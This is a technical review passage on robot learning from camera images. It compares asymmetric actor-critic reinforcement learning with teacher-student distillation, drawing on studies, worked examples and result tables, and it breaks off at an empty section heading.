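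In the hand example, the camera indicates the correct side 80% of the time. When it indicates left, the untrained hand sometimes reaches left and sometimes right. The simulator contains the object's true position, so it can score every reach. Reaching left scores 0.8 on average and reaching right scores 0.2, so training makes reaching left increasingly likely. The hand comes to always follow the camera and scores 0.80, while the ideal distillate scores 0.68. Both methods average over the hidden state, but distillation averages the teacher's actions, whereas direct training averages the values of the policy's own actions.

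### Asymmetric actor-critic

The usual way to do this is the asymmetric actor-critic, which Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, brought to robotics. An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks together. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* is the value estimator. Ordinarily both receive the same input. Pinto and colleagues gave the actor camera images and gave the critic the simulator's true state, such as the positions and velocities of the robot's joints and of the block it was handling. Training repeats three steps:

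1. The actor receives an image o and outputs an action a, with some random noise added for exploration. The simulator records the image, the true state s, the action, the reward r, and the image o′ and state s′ that follow.
2. The critic Q(s, a) learns to predict the return that follows an action. Its target is the reward plus its own discounted prediction for the next step:

L_critic = (Q(s, a) − [r + γ Q(s′, π(o′))])²

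3. The actor shifts its output toward actions that the critic rates more highly:

L_actor = −Q(s, π(o))

The critic's target uses the next action π(o′), which the actor chooses from the next image. The critic therefore learns the return this policy will get with its limited sensors, not the return a fully informed policy would get. After training, developers discard the critic and deploy the actor unchanged.

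For a policy that outputs probabilities and has a memory, the general form of the update is

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The gradient of log π is the change in the policy's parameters that makes the chosen action more probable, and Q scales that change. The privileged state s appears only in Q.

Pinto and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that had to move a block to a position shown in a goal image. The arm earned a reward only when the block was very close to the goal. Because such rewards are rare at first, they also stored each attempt again with a place the block had actually reached as the goal, a technique called hindsight experience replay. For comparison, they trained an expert on the full state until it did the task perfectly, then distilled it with DAgger. In simulation, the DAgger student learned faster at first but levelled off below the asymmetric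 actor-critic. These are the successes on the real arm, in five trials per task:

| How the policy learned | Pick up | Push forward | Move to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric actor-critic | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Same, but critic receives images | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DAgger | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior cloning | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, without varied rendering | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five trials are few, but the differences are large. It is less clear what they show about hidden state. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the DAgger student may have fallen short because the expert used information missing from the image. Velocity could be part of that information, since a single frame does not reveal it. But Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, point out that the camera had an almost complete, unobstructed view of the workspace, which makes these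 tasks nearly fully observable.

### Why the critic also needs the history

Pinto and colleagues gave their critic only the state. Such a critic can misdirect the training of a policy with memory, because the state does not record what the policy has already observed.

Suppose again that the hand can look before it reaches, for a penalty of 0.05, and that its camera then returns to its starting position. The object has not moved, so the look changes the hand's memory but not the simulator's state. PPO and similar algorithms use a critic V that rates situations instead of actions, and they estimate an action's value as its reward plus the value of the situation that follows.

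If the policy looks in one attempt out of ten, it averages 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.815. A critic that receives only the state has to assign the same value before and after a look, and with one-step targets that value settles at 0.815. Looking then appears to be worth −0.05 + 0.815 = 0.765, which is less than the 0.80 for reaching straight away, so training makes looking rarer even though it is the better choice. With this critic, looking would become more common only if the policy already looked in more than a third of its attempts.

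A critic that also receives the history can distinguish the two situations. It learns that the situation after looking is worth 1.00, so looking is worth 0.95 and becomes more common.

Baisero and Amato proved that the problem is general. If two histories lead to the same belief but the policy acts differently after each, the histories usually have different values. A state-only critic gives both the same value on average, because the probabilities of the hidden states are the same, so at least one of its values is wrong. They also showed that, for a policy with memory, the value of a state is generally not well defined, because it depends on which histories led there. The critic's target can therefore keep shifting during training.

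A policy without memory can have the problem too. In one of their examples, a good state always produces the observation "good", and a bad state produces "good" or "bad" at random. The policy repeats its latest observation as its action and earns 1 whenever that action is "good". After a first observation of "good", it is certain to earn 1 on that step, and the belief is two-thirds good and one-third bad. A state-only critic doesn't take the observation into account, so it values the two states at 1 and 0.5 for the step, and the average under that belief is only 5/6.

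Their remedy is a critic V(h, s) that receives both history and state. Averaging it over the belief gives exactly the value of the history:

V(h) = Σₛ b(s) V(h, s)

The policy gradient is therefore the same on average as with a perfect critic that never received the state. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state still helps because it is a ready-made summary of the history. A critic with only the history has to learn to interpret long sequences of observations before it can value them, and receiving the true state spares it much of that learning. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) supports a related explanation with a proof for critics that are linear in their inputs. When a policy's memory treats histories that imply different beliefs about the state as the same, an ordinary critic's error bound contains extra terms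 that disappear if the critic also receives the state. Privileged critics should therefore help most when the policy's memory loses a lot of information.

Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs per setting. In two of the tasks, called Heaven-Hell, the agent reaches a fork where one exit gives a reward of 1 and the other gives -1. It can find out which is which only by first visiting a "priest" at another dead end. Only the critic with both history and state produced agents that solved these two tasks. The state-only critic failed completely on four of the eight tasks, learned slowly to a poor result on two, became unstable on another, and did well on only one. The critic with both history and state matched or beat the other two on every task.

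The combined critic usually needs its own recurrent network to process the history, which adds computation to training. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) proved that this second network is unnecessary. The policy's next action depends on the history only through the policy's memory, and what happens next in the environment depends only on the state and the action. A critic that receives the state and a copy of that memory can therefore predict the return as well as one that receives the state and the full history.

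They trained a small simulated quadrotor to catch another by using a 64-by-64-pixel camera image. Their critic learned faster than the one with its own recurrent network, but had only a slight advantage over a state-only critic, even in an arena where a wall could hide the other aircraft. The bias can therefore be small in a realistic task, perhaps because the pursuer did not have to go out of its way for information, as the Heaven-Hell agent did.

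### How many attempts the method needs

Training with an unbiased gradient can still take an impractical number of attempts. Cai and colleagues proved this for the plain asymmetric actor-critic, in which the critic receives both state and history and the policy is a table of probabilities. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the number of attempts it needs in the worst case grows faster than any power of the problem's size, even when the observations are informative, meaning that their constant g is well above zero.

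The plain algorithm runs a batch of attempts and then updates the policy only for the histories those attempts reached, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Earlier work showed that computing a near-optimal policy for these problems takes more than polynomial time, even with an exact model of the environment. An algorithm that does little computation per attempt must therefore make more than polynomially many attempts.

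Their repair is to do more computing per attempt. The policy's memory z holds the last L observations and actions. In each round, the algorithm updates the policy for every possible memory, including those that no attempt reached, and weights the critic's values by an estimated belief b̂:

π_new(a | z) ∝ π_old(a | z) · exp( η Σₛ b̂(s | z) Q(z, s, a) )

Here η is a step size. Suppose the hand's camera has indicated left, the policy reaches left or right with equal probability, and η = 1. The weighted values are 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, so the odds of reaching left are multiplied by exp(0.6), or about 1.8, and the probability of reaching left rises to 65%. After five rounds it is 95%. This method calculates the average over the hidden state directly, whereas the plain method would do so by sampling many attempts.

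The algorithm learns b̂ with the simulator's help. It trains fully informed policies to visit each state and records the next state and the sensor readings. It drops states that are too hard to reach and redistributes their probability, so that a few badly measured states do not spoil the estimate. The fully informed policies use privileged state to choose actions during this exploration, but the deployed policy never imitates those actions.

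Cai and colleagues proved that, with this change, a polynomial number of attempts is enough. The computing time still grows somewhat faster than polynomially because there are so many possible memories. Two observations, two actions and a memory of ten steps give about a million. With camera images the table would be impossibly large, and the method assumes that the simulator provides the exact state. Cai and colleagues tested it on random problems with two or three hidden states, where it used fewer attempts than the plain version and earned more reward. They acknowledge that scaling it up would take considerable engineering. For now, the result is more useful for explaining why the plain method can be slow than for training robots.

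### The cost of simulating cameras

A more immediate problem for robots with cameras is that producing images takes a lot of memory. Reinforcement learning needs many copies of the scene running at once, because each copy gives only a noisy indication of how to improve the policy. In *End-to-end RL Improves Dexterous Grasping Policies*, Singh, Van Wyk and colleagues (2025) measured the memory needed to train a robot arm with a four-fingered hand to grasp objects. Without cameras, 4,096 copies of the scene fit in 14 GB of graphics memory. With 320 by 240 depth cameras, which record the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel, 256 copies took 44 GB, or about 50 times as much memory per copy.

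The learning algorithm also has to store the images until it has used them. The images from just 16 steps of 512 copies take up another 2.5 GB.

The usual way to use several graphics cards is for each card to run its own simulator, store its own images and compute its own updates. Each simulator also loads the same object models and other assets, which wastes memory. Singh and colleagues instead ran the simulator on three cards and put all the learning and stored images on a fourth. This doubled the number of copies on the same machine. They trained five policies with each arrangement, widening the range of simulated physics as each policy improved:

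| Image size | Arrangement | Copies of the scene | Policies that reached the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 × 120 | Every card does both | 4,096 | 1 of 5 |
| 160 × 120 | Separate cards | 8,400 | 5 of 5 |
| 320 × 240 | Every card does both | 1,024 | 0 of 5 |
| 320 × 240 | Separate cards | 2,100 | 1 of 5 |

Memory was therefore a large part of the difficulty. A team that tried the standard setup at the higher resolution might have concluded that reinforcement learning from images does not work for this task.

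Colour images take even more computation to render than depth images, because realistic colour depends on how light travels through the scene. DRIFT, Marangola and colleagues' method for training directly on colour images, reduces this computation by using rasterization, which draws surfaces quickly without tracing the paths of light. The policy processes the images with a network that was pretrained on natural photographs and stays frozen during training. Freezing the network avoids computing updates for it, and the algorithm can compute each image's features once and reuse them in all four passes over a batch. Simulation took up most of the training time when the team used ray tracing instead, and updating the image network took up most of it when they unfroze that network. DRIFT's critic receives only the state, and its policy has no memory, so the bias that Baisero and Amato describe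 could arise wherever the wrist camera misses something important. The method nevertheless outperformed two-phase distillation on a real arm in two of three tasks.

### Learning from depth, then copying to colour

Singh and colleagues took an intermediate route, in which the teacher, like the student, works from a camera. They used reward to train a policy on depth images, then distilled it into a student with two colour cameras side by side.

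Two colour images contain nearly all the information in a depth image. A point in the scene appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two pictures, and the shift gives its distance:

distance = focal length × separation of the cameras / shift

With a focal length of 400 pixels and cameras 6 cm apart, a point that shifts by 40 pixels between the two images is 60 cm away, and one that shifts by 48 pixels is 50 cm away. The student can therefore usually infer the depth image with little uncertainty, so it has little to average over. Some gap remains on blank or shiny surfaces, where points are hard to match, and where only one camera has a clear view. But a teacher that receives the object's pose still has that pose when the arm completely hides the object from both cameras.

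Singh and colleagues use the case of an arm blocking the camera's view of the object to explain why training from images should change the robot's behavior. A state-based teacher picks the object up anyway. A student that copies it has to reach for something it cannot locate, and never learns to move the arm out of the way. A policy that learns from depth images loses reward whenever it cannot locate the object, so training favors keeping the view clear.

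They trained three depth teachers and three state teachers and distilled all of them into students with two colour cameras. The state teachers received the object's pose and a label for its type. In simulation, the depth teachers' students were holding an object in the air more of the time. On the real robot, the task was to clear 30 objects of different sizes, shapes and weights from a table into a bin:

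| System | Teacher's input | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DextrAH-G, an earlier system with a depth-camera student | State | 87% |
| DextrAH-RGB, an earlier system with a two-camera student | State | 77% |
| Singh and colleagues, standard arrangement | Depth | 87% |
| Singh and colleagues, separate cards | Depth | 93% |

DextrAH-RGB is the closest comparison because its student has the same design. If each figure comes from one pass over the 30 objects, 93% and 77% correspond to 28 and 23 successes, and the difference could be due to chance. The simulated comparison is stronger evidence, but it has only three training runs on each side. Singh and colleagues did not measure how often the arm blocked the view, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

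The study supports only part of the case for direct training, because the deployed policy learned by imitation. Supporters of limiting the teacher could also cite it, since a depth teacher is limited to what a student with two cameras can imitate. The study's main lesson may be that a teacher's inputs matter more than whether there is a teacher.

### Exploration and the simulator's accuracy

A privileged critic can rate only the behavior that the policy tries. An untrained policy working from images acts almost at random, and if it never picks up the block, the critic has no success to learn from. Pinto and colleagues had to start half of their simulated picking attempts with the block already in the gripper. When they trained their method without hindsight replay, it failed in all 15 trials on the real arm. A distilled student has the teacher's example from the start. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues'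 blind robot learned to walk this way, although training on reward alone failed.

Privileged state can make exploration easier without a teacher to imitate, either through state-visiting policies like those of Cai and colleagues or by starting attempts from useful states. With either method, the policy may still not learn that gathering information is useful.

The critic's value estimates are also only as accurate as the simulator. If simulated fingers grip better than real ones, the critic will give a loose grasp a high value, and the policy will learn to use it. To avoid such errors, Marangola and colleagues moved the real arm's joints back and forth at changing speeds, recorded the motion, and adjusted the simulated motors and friction until the simulated arm moved the same way. They also matched the simulated camera to the real one. Even so, DRIFT's success rate at inserting a peg fell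 from 82% in simulation to 67% on the robot.

Like fine-tuning, training directly on reward can teach a policy to rely on visual cues that exist only in the simulator. When Pinto and colleagues trained policies without varying textures, lighting or camera position, the policies worked perfectly in simulation but failed every trial on the real arm. When they varied everything except the camera's position, the policies still failed every trial of picking and pushing, but succeeded in four of five trials of moving the block to a target.

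Training on real hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but the critic can no longer be given the complete state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the critic does not need it, because any signal that depends on the state can be added to its input without biasing the policy gradient. In the paper's tests, well-chosen partial signals matched or beat the full state. A lab could therefore use external cameras to track only the object's position during training, give that position to the critic, and remove the cameras before deployment.

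## When distillation beats direct reinforcement learning

*When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares image-based policies trained in simulation by two-phase distillation with ones trained directly on reward. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up a peg, line it up and push it into a hole in the side of a box, with little room for error. The distilled students succeeded in 71% of attempts, and the directly trained policies never succeeded. In another task, which was to make a two-legged figure run, direct training scored 812 out of a possible 1,000 and distillation scored 771. Supporters of each method can therefore name tasks on which it wins, but they disagree about which kinds of task those are when both methods get the same effort.

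### The 16-task comparison

Mu and colleagues used eight tasks for robot arms, five in which simulated bodies run, swim or balance, and three for a simulated hand. Each teacher learned from the simulator's state until its score stopped improving, and its student then learned from images by DAgger. The direct method was an asymmetric actor-critic. Each result averages three training runs. These are 11 of the 16 tasks, with returns out of 1,000 where there is no percent sign:

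| Task | Distillation | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 70.8% | 0% |
| Carry a ball with a hand | 48.8% | 0% |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 83.7% | 10.5% |
| Lift a bucket with two arms | 75.3% | 20.2% |
| Open a drawer | 95.7% | 43.7% |
| Humanoid walking | 296 | 92 |
| Turn a faucet | 73.9% | 71.6% |
| Stack two cubes | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Pick up a cube | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Two-legged running | 771 | 812 |
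| Swimming | 509 | 594 |

Distillation clearly beat direct training on eight of the 16 tasks, meaning that their 95% intervals did not overlap. Direct training was clearly ahead on three, by at most 17%, and the intervals overlapped on the other five. Distillation also gave more consistent results. On the faucet task, direct training's interval ran from 57% to 86%, while distillation's was less than a percentage point wide.

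Distillation took less time than direct reinforcement learning on most tasks, since only its second phase needs images. It had no clear advantage in the number of simulated steps on tasks that both methods could solve, because the teacher's steps count too.

Mu and colleagues called a task easy if reinforcement learning on the simulator's state converged within 4 million steps, and hard otherwise. Distillation was far better than direct reinforcement learning on the hard tasks and equal or slightly worse on the easy ones. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off isn't rigorous, and it probably favors distillation, because it measures how much trial and error a task needs when the learner has the true state. In distillation, the teacher does that trial and error with clean inputs that take little compute, while direct training does it with images, so a task that needs a lot of it suits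 distillation almost by definition. Reinforcement learning on the true state also handled the hard tasks well, so each had a competent teacher.

The cut-off also doesn't measure how much information the student lacks. A task in which a hand can look before it reaches would count as easy, because a learner given the object's true position solves it almost immediately. Yet the student loses 0.27 of a possible 1 by imitating the teacher. None of the 16 tasks seems to require searching for something hidden, so the benchmark mainly compares how well the two methods learn to use images.

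Mu and colleagues suspect that direct training failed on the hard tasks because noisy updates during exploration kept the image network from learning useful features. They ran more than 500 experiments to choose settings, but the tasks they name for this purpose do not include peg insertion or carrying the ball, the two on which direct training scored zero. Better settings might have raised those scores. Distillation did well on both tasks with settings from other tasks, which is an advantage for a team with little time for tuning.

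More recent methods have narrowed the difference. On a similar peg task in 2026, direct training by Marangola and colleagues succeeded in 82% of simulated attempts, compared with 79% for distillation with the same amount of computing. The 2024 result is good evidence that distillation was the safer choice for hard tasks with the methods available then, but weaker evidence that such tasks inherently favor it.

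### A model of unreliable observations

Song and colleagues instead looked for the dividing line in how randomly the world changes. In their model, the sensor reading at each step identifies the hidden state exactly with probability 1 − d. With probability d, the reading is corrupted, so it can take any value and may point to the wrong state. A camera that indicates the correct side of a table 90% of the time fits the model with d = 0.1.

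Suppose first that the object never moves. One reading is wrong 10% of the time, but the majority of three readings is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the majority of seven only 0.3%. The student soon assigns nearly all its probability to one side, so averaging the teacher's actions over its belief does almost no harm. The same holds if the object moves but its state and the robot's actions fully determine how, because the student can carry what it has learned from one step to the next. Song and colleagues call these *deterministic dynamics*, though the starting state can still be random.

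Now suppose the object jumps to a random side before every reading. Earlier readings then carry no information about where it is, so the student is wrong 10% of the time no matter how much it remembers.

For deterministic dynamics, Song and colleagues proved an upper limit on what distillation loses. Let H be the number of steps, N the number of hidden states and L the number of recent steps in the student's memory, and scale the total return to lie between 0 and 1. If the teacher is optimal, then

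J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ c·d + 2H√N · (8d)^(L/2)

where c is a constant. The first term covers the early steps, before the belief has sharpened, and it does not grow with the length of the task. The second covers what the student loses by forgetting everything older than L steps, and it shrinks quickly as memory grows if d is below 1/8. With 100 steps, 100 states and d = 0.01, the second term is about 1 for a memory of six steps, which is no guarantee at all. It is 0.08 for eight steps and 0.007 for ten. The proof allows c to be very large, so the theorem is more useful for how the loss scales than for predicting its size.

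Under random dynamics no such limit exists. Song and colleagues constructed a problem like the jumping object, in which the teacher always acts on the true state, and proved that for every policy restricted to the history,

distance from the teacher ≥ ½ · min(1, d·H)

The distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any one event. With d = 0.1 and 20 steps, the teacher chooses correctly every time, while the best deployable policy gets all 20 right in 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of attempts. The distance is therefore at least 88 percentage points, and a longer memory can't reduce it.

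This result concerns how closely a student can match the teacher's behavior, not how much reward it loses. If each correct choice in the example earns 1/20, the teacher scores 1.00, the best deployable policy 0.90 and the ideal distillate 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. These scores are the same for a task of any length. If the task pays only for 20 correct choices in a row, the best deployable policy succeeds 12% of the time and the ideal distillate 2%. Random dynamics are therefore most damaging when mistakes are hard to undo.

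Reinforcement learning has a different guarantee. Song and colleagues proved that an existing algorithm, which uses no privileged state, can get within

(8d)^(L/3) × (a polynomial in the numbers of states, observations and steps)

of the best deployable policy, whether or not the dynamics are random. The price is computing time, which grows exponentially with L.

The two methods need different things from memory. In this model, a student that remembers only the last few steps has nearly the same belief as one that remembers everything, even under random dynamics, because these make old readings less relevant. A reinforcement learner can work with this belief even when it is uncertain, because it learns which action works best under that uncertainty. A distilled student also needs the belief to be close to certain, and more memory can't make it so if the world keeps changing.

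Several assumptions limit how far this carries over to robots. The model has finitely many states, actions and observations, and the distillation result applies to a variant of DAgger that learns a separate policy for each step. The formula above also assumes unlimited data; with finite data, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with L. The reinforcement learning guarantee covers a specialized algorithm, not PPO or similar methods.

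The most doubtful assumption is that each reading is corrupted independently of the last. When an arm blocks the camera in one frame, it will probably block the next one too, so several readings in a row can be useless and memory will help less than the formulas imply. The model also assumes that a clean reading arrives with probability 1 − d whatever the robot does, so the modeled robot can never improve its view by moving.

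### Experiments with motor noise

Song and colleagues then tested the prediction on three simulated bodies whose controllers learn from camera images: a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. They repeated each experiment five times and ran every method until it stopped improving. In the first set of experiments, the dynamics were deterministic, so the bodies moved exactly as commanded. DAgger reached the highest score on all three bodies and did so faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the teacher's training time. Behavior cloning was competitive on the walker but not on the dog or the humanoid.

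The walker result conflicts with the 16-task comparison, in which direct training did better on the same running task. The two studies used different algorithms, and Song and colleagues' reinforcement learner had no privileged critic, which may have put it at a disadvantage. On easier tasks, the ranking seems to depend as much on the implementation as on the type of method.

For the second set, they added random noise to every motor command of the humanoid and the dog, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The noise makes the next state partly unpredictable, even for a student that knows the current state exactly. Reinforcement learning generally improved relative to DAgger as the noise increased, and it performed better than DAgger at the higher levels. They also varied the student's memory between two and four frames. A longer memory sometimes helped reinforcement learning but increased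 training time, and it did not help distillation.

The theory predicts this pattern, but the test is indirect. Nobody measured d for these tasks, and images of a moving body probably don't match the model's clean and corrupted readings very well. A further check by Song and colleagues supports the explanation. They compared state predictors with short and long memories and found that the motor noise made little difference to how closely the predictions matched. If the noise had mainly made a short memory inadequate, the predictions should have differed more.

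Reinforcement learning outperformed distillation on the noisy tasks when trained to convergence, so a team that has to stop earlier because of limited computing might still get a better policy from distillation. The noise was also artificial. Real motors have persistent errors, such as friction that rises as a joint warms up, and a student can learn to estimate these from its history.

### Choosing a method for a new task

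Together, these studies suggest four questions for a team to ask about a new task. The order of the questions is an inference, and no one has tested the whole procedure.

| Question | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the student's history reveal what the teacher acts on? | If not, change the teacher or train on reward | Tested in small tasks and some robot simulations; no known threshold |
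| 2. Does the world keep changing at random in ways that affect the teacher's actions? | If so, lean toward reward | Tested on two simulated bodies with artificial noise |
| 3. Is the task hard to learn even from the true state? | If so, begin with distillation | Tested on 16 tasks with 2024 methods |
| 4. Do images slow the simulator down a lot? | If so, lean toward distillation | Time savings tested; break-even point inferred |

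To test whether the student's history contains enough information to copy the teacher, the team can train a network to predict the teacher's actions from that history, using situations that the student reaches. Predicting the hidden state as well helps to show which information is missing. When Song and colleagues predicted the hidden state from images, the largest errors were in how fast the limbs were turning. The error was 0.82 for the left ankle's speed and 0.006 for the left elbow's angle, on a scale where 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average. A teacher that relies heavily on joint speeds would be hard to copy from those images, and adding joint sensors would be an obvious fix. Nobody has established how large an error should rule out distillation.

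Sometimes the student can't see a distinction that doesn't matter for the task. A symmetrical peg can look the same in two orientations, but a teacher that receives its pose may still handle the two differently. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) replaced such a teacher with one that receives a cloud of points from the objects' surfaces, and made the rewards and starting positions symmetrical. Its students inserted the peg in 98–99% of simulated attempts. Yin and colleagues, whose peg task the paper used, had reported about 50% success in simulation for image-based students with a pose-based teacher. The newer students also learned by DAgger instead of from recorded attempts, so the change of teacher may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result shows that a large teacher-student gap is not by itself a reason to abandon distillation.

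If the student has to search for the missing fact, whether distillation beats direct reinforcement learning depends on the kind of search. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three doors, one of which is correct and stays correct for several attempts. The student tries a door, and training then pairs the record of its failed attempts with the teacher's complete route to the correct door. After a failure at door A, that route leads to B in half of the training examples and to C in the rest, so the student learns to choose between B and C instead of trying A again. It needs two attempts on average, compared with three for a student that picks a door at random each time.

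Imitating complete routes should also help the student commit to one door, whereas step-by-step averaging left the student wandering in the corridor task. Poddar and colleagues tested 11 environments and report about twice the return of other methods for the same number of exploratory attempts, with up to 100 times fewer training interactions than reinforcement learning. So a task that involves searching doesn't necessarily require training with reward.

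Distillation suits searches in which the student can discover that its guess about the hidden state is wrong by taking the action the teacher would take if the guess were right. It would probably not teach a robot hand to move its camera before reaching, because the teacher never does that, whatever the hidden state. The alternatives for such tasks are direct reinforcement learning and a teacher that learns from its student's results.

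A quantity can be unknown without being random. The weight of a box may differ between attempts, but it stays fixed while the robot carries the box, so each step adds evidence and the deterministic case is the better guide. Patches of ice that appear without warning are closer to the random case. To check whether randomness is causing the teacher-student gap, a team could reduce the randomness in the simulator and repeat the distillation. If the gap shrinks a lot, randomness is a likely cause, though no study has tried this check in this form. Before giving up on distillation, the team could also train the teacher with extra motor noise, which improved the students in Song and colleagues' noisy tasks.

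Training a teacher on the true state takes little compute, so it is a useful first experiment. Mu and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how long this training takes. If the teacher converges quickly, direct training on images is worth trying, since it avoids the distillation phase and the work of choosing when to stop training the teacher. If the teacher needs a very long run, direct training on images will probably need longer still. If the teacher never succeeds, there is nothing to distill, and the team should first check the rewards or the starting positions. Mu and colleagues also recommend direct training when the simulator can't supply a compact state.

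Distillation saves more simulation time when rendering slows the simulator more. Suppose that a simulator runs 100,000 steps per second without cameras and 10,000 with them, and that reinforcement learning needs a billion steps either way. Direct training then takes about 28 hours of simulation. A teacher takes 2.8 hours, and a student that needs 100 million rendered steps takes another 2.8, so distillation is five times faster. If cameras only halve the simulator's speed, direct training takes 5.6 hours and distillation 3.3, and the simpler setup of direct training may be worth the extra time. These figures leave out the time to train the image network, which can take longer than the simulation. Marangola and colleagues reduced that time by freezing a pretrained network, but Yin and colleagues found that freezing theirs made their distilled students much worse, so a team has to test this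 with its own network.

Newer algorithms can also reduce the number of images that direct training needs. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each rendered scene with several copies that have no camera. The copies replay the policy's actions with small random changes, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward the changes that raised the return. This method trained image-based policies for walking and for handling objects in a few hours each on a single consumer graphics card. However, a copy without a camera cannot react to anything new that a camera would have shown, so the method probably gives the policy little reason to look around. That is a risk for a team that answered "only after looking" to the first question.

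The answers to these questions can conflict. Humanoid walking is difficult, and both studies found that distillation did better on it when the motors were exact. With enough motor noise, reinforcement learning did better. Randomness mattered more than difficulty in that one case, which is the main reason to ask about randomness first. The result comes from a single algorithm trained for up to 50,000 episodes, and a team that can't train for that long may do better to distill first and then fine-tune on reward.

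## Whether the loss comes from missing information or from imitation itself

Engineers could train a teacher for the reaching hand on the camera alone, without the object's true position. The teacher would learn from reward to follow the camera, which scores 0.80, and a student that copied it perfectly would score the same. The teacher's action would depend only on what the student receives, so the student would not have to average over different actions for the same input. If real robots behave the same way, the loss in distillation comes from the teacher having information the student lacks, and better sensors, a longer memory or a more limited teacher should remove it.

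Marangola and colleagues suspect that imitation itself also has a weakness. One possible reason is that an imitation loss treats an error of a given size the same whether the gripper is crossing empty space or about to meet the edge of a hole, whereas reward depends on what the error leads to. A student could then perform worse than its teacher even if both had the same inputs. A perfect copy of that teacher would perform equally well, so the shortfall would have to come from imperfect training, and it would probably be largest in conditions that the training did not cover.

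### DRIFT and distillation under changed conditions

Marangola and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by comparing DRIFT, their method for training directly on colour images, with two-phase distillation. Both methods used the same policy network, camera images and joint readings, and in the main comparison they also used the same frozen image encoder. Each method had the equivalent of 150 hours on one NVIDIA L40S graphics card. The distilled students learned by DAgger from a teacher that received object poses and velocities.

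The robot arm's three tasks were to lift a cube, push a T-shaped block onto a marked goal without grasping it (Push-T), and insert a square peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance.

| Task | Method | Simulation | Real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | DRIFT | 82.3% | 66.7% | 30 |
| Peg insertion | Distillation, frozen encoder | 78.5% | 23.3% | 30 |
| Peg insertion | Distillation, encoder also trained | 74.6% | 6.7% | 30 |
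| Push-T | DRIFT | 99.3% | 76.7% | 30 |
| Push-T | Distillation, frozen encoder | 93.6% | 30.0% | 30 |
| Push-T | Distillation, encoder also trained | 92.1% | 16.7% | 30 |
| Lift a cube | DRIFT | 99.7% | 100% | 20 |
| Lift a cube | Distillation, frozen encoder | 96.4% | 100% | 20 |

The methods performed similarly in simulation, but on the real arm their results differed widely on every task except lifting the cube. For Push-T, the 95% intervals are 59% to 88% for DRIFT and 17% to 48% for distillation with the frozen encoder, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

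The two policies differed even on the cube task once the objects changed. Both had trained on a single black 4 cm cube. On four new objects, with 20 real trials per object, DRIFT succeeded 88.8% of the time and the distilled student 50.0%.

To find out whether changed conditions were the cause, Marangola and colleagues altered the simulator for the peg and Push-T tasks. They made objects up to four times heavier or 1.2 times larger, put goals and starting positions outside the training range, shifted or narrowed the camera's view, and pushed the gripper with a force of 80 newtons. DRIFT's average success rate was 8.6% higher than distillation's under the original conditions. The changes cut distillation's success rate by about 42% and DRIFT's by 14%. These percentages are relative, so if the distilled students had started at 80%, DRIFT would have started at about 87%, and the changes would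 have left them at about 46% and 75%.

In simulation, the distilled student fell about 6 points short of a perfect score on Push-T. DRIFT reached 99.3% with the same camera, so missing information can explain less than one point of that gap. The student could have lost the rest by copying a teacher that acts on more than the camera shows.

### What DRIFT does not separate

Unlike DRIFT's policies, the distilled students learned by imitation, and the policy they imitated had privileged state. Either difference could make a student fragile. Suppose the teacher's action depends on how fast the block is turning, which a single image hardly reveals. The student may learn to rely on faint visual cues that happen to correlate with fast turning in the simulated images. These cues would help under the training conditions but mislead the student once the camera or the objects change. Missing information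 would then hurt performance only a little in the original simulator but much more on the real arm, which is the pattern Marangola and colleagues found.

The students were also not fine-tuned on reward, although such fine-tuning greatly improved DoorMan's student. The experiment therefore compares direct training with plain distillation, and a fine-tuned student might have kept more of its success. DRIFT's critic also received the privileged state during training, so the experiment does not compare training with that state to training without it.

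A large drop in success from simulation to the real arm does not by itself show that imitation is at fault. In the same study, Marangola and colleagues also trained DRIFT on the peg task with other frozen encoders. Two of these reached about 73% success in simulation, compared with 82% for the standard encoder, but only 3% and 10% on the real arm, compared with 67%. All of these policies learned from reward, so changing the encoder reduced real-world success more than changing from reward to imitation did.

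Marangola and colleagues support their explanation with research on language models, where reinforcement learning often generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The cause suggested by that research may not apply here. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared four training objectives on science questions and found that keeping old abilities depended on whether the model trained on its own outputs. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, and found that supervised training could largely avoid forgetting if the model regenerated its examples at the start of each pass. DRIFT's distilled students also trained on situations they had reached themselves, so they had this advantage too. Forgetting is also a different problem from coping with a shifted camera. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can generalize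 as well as reinforcement learning when it has enough data from a suitable source.

### A teacher with exactly the student's inputs

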